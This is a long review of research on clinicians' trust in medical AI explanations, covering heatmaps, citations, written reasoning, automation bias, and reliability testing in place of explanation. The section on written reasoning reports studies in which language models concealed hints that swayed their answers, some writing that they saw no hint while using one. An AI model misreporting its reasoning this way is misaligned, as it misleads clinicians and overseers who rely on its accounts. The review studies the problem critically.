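Confidence and trust do not always change together. In the fetal-age study, clinicians' confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations, a tiny but statistically significant increase. Their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, which may be due to chance. By the end of the study, they were also less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in practice, with average agreement down from 4.30 to 3.50. Gaube and colleagues found that marks had almost no effect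 on confidence, although radiologists were more confident when they believed that the same advice came from an AI instead of a colleague.

Reviews find similarly mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reports a significant positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed a larger set, in which 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence found an increase. Most such findings rely on clinicians' self-reports. Strong and colleagues counted 57 studies that measured trust, 41 of them mainly through questionnaires or rating scales.

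Clinicians' self-reports can be wrong even about simpler matters than trust. In a test of how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought. Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, suggest that the design clinicians trust most can also differ from the one that best helps them find errors. The radiologists most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use. They had only basic trust in another, which was too shallow to justify a cancer's stage but let them check individual lesions and catch mistakes there.

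## False reassurance when the model is wrong

Being more willing to follow a model helps clinicians only when the model is right. When it is wrong, an explanation can add false reassurance to automation bias, which can occur without any explanation. For example, a radiologist who accepts a model's unexplained "no cancer" despite a visible lump shows automation bias. If she doubted the answer until she saw a tidy heatmap, the heatmap falsely reassured her.

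Telling the two apart takes an experiment that gives everyone wrong advice and gives only some of them explanations:

false reassurance = share who follow wrong advice with an explanation − share who follow it without one

A negative figure would mean that explanations help expose errors. Researchers cannot knowingly give bad advice during real patients' care, so the evidence comes from reader studies and simulations.

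### The pull of wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

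| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because nobody graded the images unaided and each gap also includes the help from correct suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged trust. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of such harm comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large the effects are.

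*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI marks. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers only partly in the mammography experiment, but here the very experienced readers were fully protected.

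Part of this deference may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

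Doctors may not correct an AI's mistakes even when they see the results of following it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they judged it more effective in the first group, rating it 69.5 against 51, when the correct rating for both was 50.

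The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the error. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, which would seem to confirm the labels unless treated and untreated patients were compared separately. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians did not realise this.

### Heatmaps that pointed away from the lungs

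The largest test of whether explanations counteract this bias is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They judged the first two cases without AI. In the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and 226 of the clinicians also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for scores above 50.

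Three of those six cases used a standard model and three used a biased one. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the three biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body-mass index was 30 or more, and the third always gave one for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

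The heatmaps should have revealed the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the pneumonia model had actually been trained to predict age. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, ribs and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates old age, but not the lungs. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

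Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore found no reliable benefit from heatmaps, but it also found no sign that they reduced accuracy. They could have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The result is evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, but it does not show that they falsely reassure clinicians.

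The harm to the affected diagnosis was probably larger than 11.3 points. The registration defines accuracy over all three diagnoses, and only one of the three scores was biased. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, its accuracy dropped by about 34 points. Most of the loss was in specificity, as expected with models that raised false alarms. The trial did not test heatmaps for disease the model missed, because low scores were shown without a heatmap.

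The pneumonia heatmap was faithful enough to show bones when the network used bones, and it showed them plainly. Of the five premises, the one that failed was either that a clinician would recognise the fault or that they would act on it. The results don't show which, because a clinician who noticed the bones but followed the score anyway would look the same as one who never noticed. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey. With a real patient, a clinician might look harder, or might have less time to look.

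### How much bad advice cancels the benefit

These figures allow a rough calculation of when the AI stops being worth having. Let b be the share of patients for whom the advice is biased in the way the trial tested. Then

average change in accuracy = (1 − b) × gain − b × loss

and the change is zero when b = gain ÷ (gain + loss). With scores alone, that is 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With heatmaps it is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%.

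The trial cannot establish whether heatmaps change how much bad advice a hospital could tolerate before clinicians did worse than they would alone. The point estimates put that threshold considerably higher with heatmaps, but the inputs are uncertain. Combining the pessimistic ends of their intervals, and then the optimistic ends, gives a range of 3% to 42% without heatmaps and 13% to 58% with them. These ranges exaggerate the uncertainty, since the extremes are unlikely to occur together, but they overlap heavily.

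The share b is also smaller than a model's error rate. The standard model made ordinary mistakes too, and the 2.9 and 4.4 points already include their effect. Jackson and colleagues reach a similar qualitative conclusion that clinicians who trust a system can perform worse than they would unaided if its advice is wrong often enough.

A favourable average does not help the patients who receive the bad advice. If a biased pneumonia model misleads clinicians about 10% of patients, all of them over 80, the formula gives an overall gain of about 1.5 points without heatmaps. Only the other patients benefit, and these older patients still bear the full loss.

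### Good explanations for bad answers

The Michigan heatmaps were designed to look wrong when the advice was wrong. In practice, an explanation may look right beside a wrong answer, or wrong beside a right one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers with right-looking and wrong-looking explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images. A model suggested one finding for every image, and 70% of these suggestions were right. A quarter of the suggestions came without an explanation, a quarter with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a quarter with a written explanation, and a quarter with both.

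Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This differs from both faithfulness and plausibility, since a statement about an X-ray can be true whether or not the model used it and whether or not it convinces anyone. The researchers gave each combination a name:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing | Misleading |
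| **Right advice** | Confusing | Convincing |

Averaged over all cases, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the four ways of presenting advice, but the average hid effects that explanations had in particular cases. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When the explanation's quality matched the advice, people did best with heatmaps and text together.

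When the model's advice was wrong, text alone was the most dangerous format, leaving people 6.2 points less accurate than heatmaps did and 7.3 points less accurate than text and heatmaps combined. When wrong advice came with comparatively correct text, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with the same kind of wrong advice without an explanation, so the text itself gave false reassurance. The problem extends to other additions that make an answer look well supported, such as the citations tested in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

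It is harder to say how often this would happen in a hospital. Wrong advice usually came with worse explanations, which is why a poor explanation can be a warning. But Kayser and colleagues chose their cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, and a real product might produce more or fewer misleading ones.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite mismatch, in which the explanation is nonsense but the advice is unchanged. They had eight clinicians choose insulin doses with a model's recommendation and a list of the factors behind it, such as recent blood glucose. For ten cases, they secretly shuffled the list so that it showed each factor with another factor's influence. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled items could be true, even in a rare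 patient.

The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior doctors. So the clinicians were evidently reading the explanations and responding to their content. The experiment is otherwise hard to interpret, because it was tiny and its measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it after reading a nonsensical explanation would count as harmed.

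### More agreement without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether richer advice leads to more appropriate reliance, in an experiment where the AI was right in 75% of trials. With the richest interface, people followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the plainest, but overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and by nearly the same amount.

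Even so, the share of trials in which they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8) to 66.9%. With these changes, the richer interface would improve results whenever the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. Most products are right far more often than that, so a study can report that richer advice improves decisions even though nobody has become better at spotting errors. The richer interface would worsen results in any group of patients for whom the AI's accuracy was below about 47%.

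The evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues describe a study that gave clinicians correct or incorrect advice and found that explanations improved their overall performance, counting both acceptance of correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice. Of the 11 studies in their review that examined whether trust matched the system's competence, three linked reliance to errors such as automation bias, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

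### Why clinicians miss the fault

A heatmap highlights part of an image, but the clinician has to work out why. If the bones are highlighted in an 85-year-old patient's image, the network could be estimating age. To recognise this, the clinician must know that highlighting marks influence on the score, that bones have no bearing on pneumonia, and that a network can estimate age from them. A clinician who considers heatmaps imprecise might assume the colour spilled over from the lungs, which is reasonable given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Jabbour blames the need to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

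Checking also takes effort and usually finds no error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as advice became more complex to verify. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Decision times did not differ significantly with the correctness of the explanation, so faulty explanations apparently did not lead people to look longer.

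People may even become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Changes to the grade often came after the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, but residents changed their confidence alone mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which the paper calls "passive reassurance".

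Even a careful check can fail, because a correct explanation may support a wrong diagnosis. A description of shading at the base of the left lung may be accurate whether the cause is pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung or inhaled stomach contents. A doctor who checks the description against the image will find that it matches, and may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

People's preferences don't show which explanations are risky either. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked text alone as the best format and heatmaps alone as the worst, below no explanation. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although all the models were equally accurate. Disliking heatmaps may have helped protect people from over-relying on them.

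### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. One makes people consider the evidence for themselves, and the other tells them more about the system through explanations or statements of certainty.

Having doctors decide before they see the advice belongs to the first family. It should make them less likely to follow a wrong answer, since they already have a view to defend. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with a customised version of the language model GPT-4 and 70 physicians, who diagnosed written cases. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but on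 the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

This does not show that deciding first fails as a safeguard. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and the AI alone scored about 87%, so relying on it was a good strategy. If deciding first protects doctors from a bad model, it could well make them less accurate with a good one. Only a trial that includes both kinds of model would show whether the protection outweighs the loss.

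The trial did reveal a weakness in the remedy. When physicians entered their own answers first, the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may therefore be falsely reassured when the AI repeats it as a second opinion. Software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

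Training doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that compared flawed with error-free AI advice. Sánchez reports that the flawed advice still misled the physicians. All of them had received training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

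Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. His mammography experiment tested none of these measures. The JAMA trial gives some reason to doubt the first. Every clinician who received AI advice in that trial saw a score from 0 to 100, but the biased models gave high scores to the patients they were wrong about, so the scores could not warn clinicians of those errors.

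Adding a heatmap to a text explanation reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, perhaps because readers could compare the two explanations. This is the most direct success among these remedies, but it comes from one study with non-specialists, and the heatmap only reversed losses that text alone had caused.

He and colleagues tried to improve the explanations. Specialists reviewed the lists of factors behind the insulin doses, and engineers turned their objections into rules for the explanation method. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules constrained only the explanations, not the dosing model. In one case, the original explanation showed a rise in blood glucose after an insulin reduction as lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, and the revised version showed it as raising the dose. This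 was an improvement if the explanation method had made a mistake, but if the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the revision hid a fault that a doctor might otherwise have caught.

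## Citations and written reasoning from language models

A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. No formula links the reasons to the answer the way Grad-CAM's formula links a heatmap to a score. Reasons written after the answer are therefore text that fits the answer, and they may not describe how the model reached it. Reasons written before the answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning, can influence it because the model builds on them. But the answer also depends directly on the question, so a cue in the question can decide the answer without appearing in the reasons.

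Users may not see these reasons in full. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products often hide the chain of thought, or replace it with a smaller model's summary or a label such as "analysing". A language model's prose is also fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas a heatmap can look odd enough to make a doctor suspicious.

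Some systems add citations. They search a collection of documents, pass the best matches to the language model, and show the reader which passages it used.

### Physicians who saw an answer and its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, whose first author also led the two melanoma trials, tested a system of this kind called CORA. It searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, judges whether the passages it found are sufficient, and if not, searches again, up to twice. The researchers recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

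The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. The study had no group that saw answers without citations and none that reconsidered the question without help, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations. The study's counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better still by copying it every time.

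CORA's answers were more often right when physicians found its citations supportive. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and for 154 of these a majority found at least one citation supportive. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 (92.9%) and on 25 of the other 38 (65.8%). Used to predict errors, these ratings would have a failure-detection AUROC of about 0.70. This compares well with the decision margin's 0.61 to 0.69 on X-rays, though the tasks are very different and the raters could draw on their own medical knowledge. But for 11 of the 24 wrong answers, most of the raters found at least one citation supportive.

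### When apparent support is worth having

CORA's answer can change whether a physician is right only if CORA and the physician disagree and one of them is right. This happened in 219 decisions. The table divides these decisions by whether the physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Kept own answer when CORA was wrong |
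|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support were much more willing to accept correct advice and much less able to resist wrong advice. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the model is the one that is right. Let q be its share of these disagreements. The physicians' final accuracy is then

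with perceived support = 0.769q + 0.348(1 − q)

without it = 0.340q + 0.920(1 − q)

Final accuracy is the same with and without perceived support when q, the share of disagreements in which the model is right, is about 57%. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, or 78%, and at that share the formulas give a final accuracy of 68% with support and 47% without. If a physician were exactly as accurate as the model, q would be 50%, because each would be right equally often when they differ. Perceived support would then lower final accuracy from 63% to 56%. Convincing citations are therefore most likely to reduce the accuracy of good specialists who use a mediocre tool.

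The threshold is imprecise because only 48 decisions involved wrong advice to a physician who had been right. Using the ends of the confidence interval for the 34.8% figure in the formula gives thresholds of 48% and 64%.

A more serious problem is that physicians judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, rather than having it assigned at random. Those who already doubted their first answer may have found a passage more convincing than those who felt sure. Doubt would then explain both the rating and the change of mind, and removing the citation might have made little difference. The calculation illustrates what would follow if perceived support caused the difference, but the study does not establish that it did.

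The paper proposes an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely share their topic, or contradict them. It also cites an earlier experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers. However, that experiment measured the trust non-experts reported, not the decisions physicians made.

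### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Researchers can test written reasoning much as they test heatmaps, by introducing an influence and checking whether the explanation reveals it. They add a hint that points to a wrong option, select the cases where the model switches to it, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

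Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on their size. It also varied with the type of hint: 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. The low rate for a professor's opinion is the most worrying for medicine, since a referral letter often contains a colleague's suspected diagnosis.

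These percentages depend on the test and on how responses are classified, so none of them is a general rate of honesty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

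The most relevant result for clinicians is that the final answers, which they are likely to read, mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning traces did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but short answers may also leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a clinician who reads only the answer often won't see the hint mentioned.

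In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a sentence stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others, so disclosing the hint did not make its answers more accurate. The disclosure would help a doctor who read the explanation and knew the hint was worthless.

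In a second experiment, the models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the models often made up the reasons afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from fever, cough, crackles and a shadow on the X-ray would cite all four and would not change the diagnosis if one were missing. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

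The same difficulty may explain why, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decisions, the reasons for correct answers often had less causal influence than those for incorrect ones. Correct answers may tend to have more evidence behind them, so that no single reason is essential. But the paper also describes a real danger, with the example of a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in the elderly usually means delirium. The student will do well until a case depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing. This is a shortcut like the chest drain, and a good textbook account of delirium would hide it.

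*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. A hint might, for example, lead a model to look for evidence in favour of option B and then to choose B because of that evidence. The stated reasons would be real but incomplete, and the missing part could be the most important one for a doctor, since it would show that the search had been one-sided. The paper also warns that searching the reasoning for mentions of a hint can mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence.

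Grading a model's written reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that checklists verify what a model states and not why it states it, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and check the effect on the answer. Agreement between repeated answers is not evidence of faithfulness either, since *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* also reports that consistent answers can come with different reasons. Medicine has few tests that intervene in this way, and nearly all use multiple-choice questions. The rates they report vary too much between models to assume that any of them applies to a newer product.

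### How lay people and physicians respond

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of written explanations with other kinds. In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without help from a classifier that classified ten of them correctly. Each person saw one kind of explanation. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

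| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to follow it. Compared with showing confidence only, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves average accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases, and this classifier was right in 83%.

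GPT-4V, a language model separate from the classifier, wrote these explanations. It received the classifier's prediction and described the photograph in a way that fitted it. For a harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, it wrote that one half did not match the other. Such statements were rarely entirely made up, but they often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and lay people readily followed correct advice even when the explanation was poor. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe in MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

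In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. The AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions hardly lowered it, whatever kind of explanation came with them, so Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient. Xu told MIT that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

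This account is plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of it. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few correct diagnoses that the AI could make worse. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects. Written explanations improved physicians' accuracy the least, by 8.1 points less than predictions shown with only a confidence level, though the difference was not significant. However, physicians' confidence correlated more closely with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08).

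The protection may also depend on whether physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, stresses that physicians deferred more when they saw the suggestion first, especially with written explanations. In the study, seeing the suggestion first raised the share of "deferential" physicians by 19 points when the explanation was written. However, the study counted physicians as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, including those who could not have diagnosed the other cases anyway.

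In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI and by 7.2 points over those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

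Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the plain diagnosis. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but they found no significant effect when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning apparently did not help radiologists spot its errors, although the researchers believe it did. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when shown the reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when shown only the diagnosis. The reasoning does not seem to have misled them either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, slightly more often than when the reasoning was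 sound.

A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, was much more dangerous. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Because the format resembles a doctor's own list of possibilities, a designer could easily have assumed it was the safest option.

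Some apparent deference to language models is coincidence, because doctors can make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running an assistant in the background even when physicians could not see it. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, their diagnosis matched its suggestion 38.8% of the time without seeing it and 55.8% of the time when they saw it with a brief rationale. Reporting only the second figure would have greatly overstated automation bias. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and the study did not test the rationales separately.

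Other evidence fits the contrast between lay people and physicians, though none of it is strong. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians clearly preferred one model, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay people trusted AI answers too much, and that physicians judged AI answers less favourably when they knew the source. But *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which written explanations made physicians agree more with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

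### Checking a reason against its source

Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models for reasons to show to users "should be actively discouraged", although they accept that reasoning can make the answers more accurate. The experiments partly support this conclusion for lay people, who lose most when the advice is wrong, but not for radiologists, who followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis.

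The best argument for written reasons is that a reader can check them. If a model writes that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, a doctor can check that against the current guideline, whereas a patch of colour on an X-ray gives the doctor nothing to look up. This works even if the reason is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. If a passage establishes that the answer is right, the reader can accept it without relying on the first premise of the argument for explanations.

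Many medical answers can be only partly checked against a source. A guideline can establish which treatment suits rosacea, but not whether a particular patient has it. The diagnosis depends on how the model weighed the findings, so an undisclosed hint or shortcut can still do harm.

Readers also have to check the sources and judge them correctly. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. The physicians in the CORA study had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still accepted passages as support for wrong answers. A passage about the right disease and drug can easily seem to prove a claim it does not address. The CORA paper suggests that software should warn when a search found little, distinguish passages that prove an answer from those that merely share its subject, and require a check before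 a physician changes an answer, but the researchers did not test these measures.

Looking up sources can also make the model itself more accurate. CORA's search improved accuracy on questions from case reports published after the models' training. Llama 4, the model the physicians used, rose from 51.3% to 62.2%, and GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which the system rated the material it found as sufficient. The gain comes from giving the model better information, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading the citations.

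## Showing reliability without explanations: trials, external validation and monitoring

A hospital can also judge a model's reliability by counting how often it is right, without explaining its outputs. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called current explanations a false hope for decisions about individual patients and recommended thorough testing instead. The philosopher Alex John London had made the underlying argument in 2019, comparing opaque AI to drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls London's position "reliabilism" and weighs it against two rival approaches, explaining opaque models and replacing them with interpretable ones.

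### The comparison with drugs

London's argument starts from the fact that doctors use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that medical explanations are often wrong, because knowledge of how diseases work is incomplete. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Explanations of AI have the further problem that a model learns associations in its data, so even a faithful account of them would not reveal causes. As Grote reconstructs it, London concludes that AI should meet the same standard as other treatments, preferably in a randomised trial, and that a model that passes may remain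 opaque.

The mastectomy case shows that a convincing explanation cannot replace a trial, but an explanation may still be useful before one. A trial of sending low-risk pneumonia patients home would have revealed the problem with the asthma rule by harming patients, whereas reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone. A supporter of London could reply that the rule was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the error was using it to decide who should receive that care. That seems right, and it means researchers must test a model on the decision it will inform as well as on its predictions. But someone still has to notice the difference between predicting and deciding before the trial begins, or the trial could harm patients.

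Grote objects that trial results for AI transfer less well than results for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the effect will be similar elsewhere. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients differ. He cites a detector of diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Each hospital therefore has a reason to test the model on its own patients. London's position is compatible with this testing, though it adds some expense.

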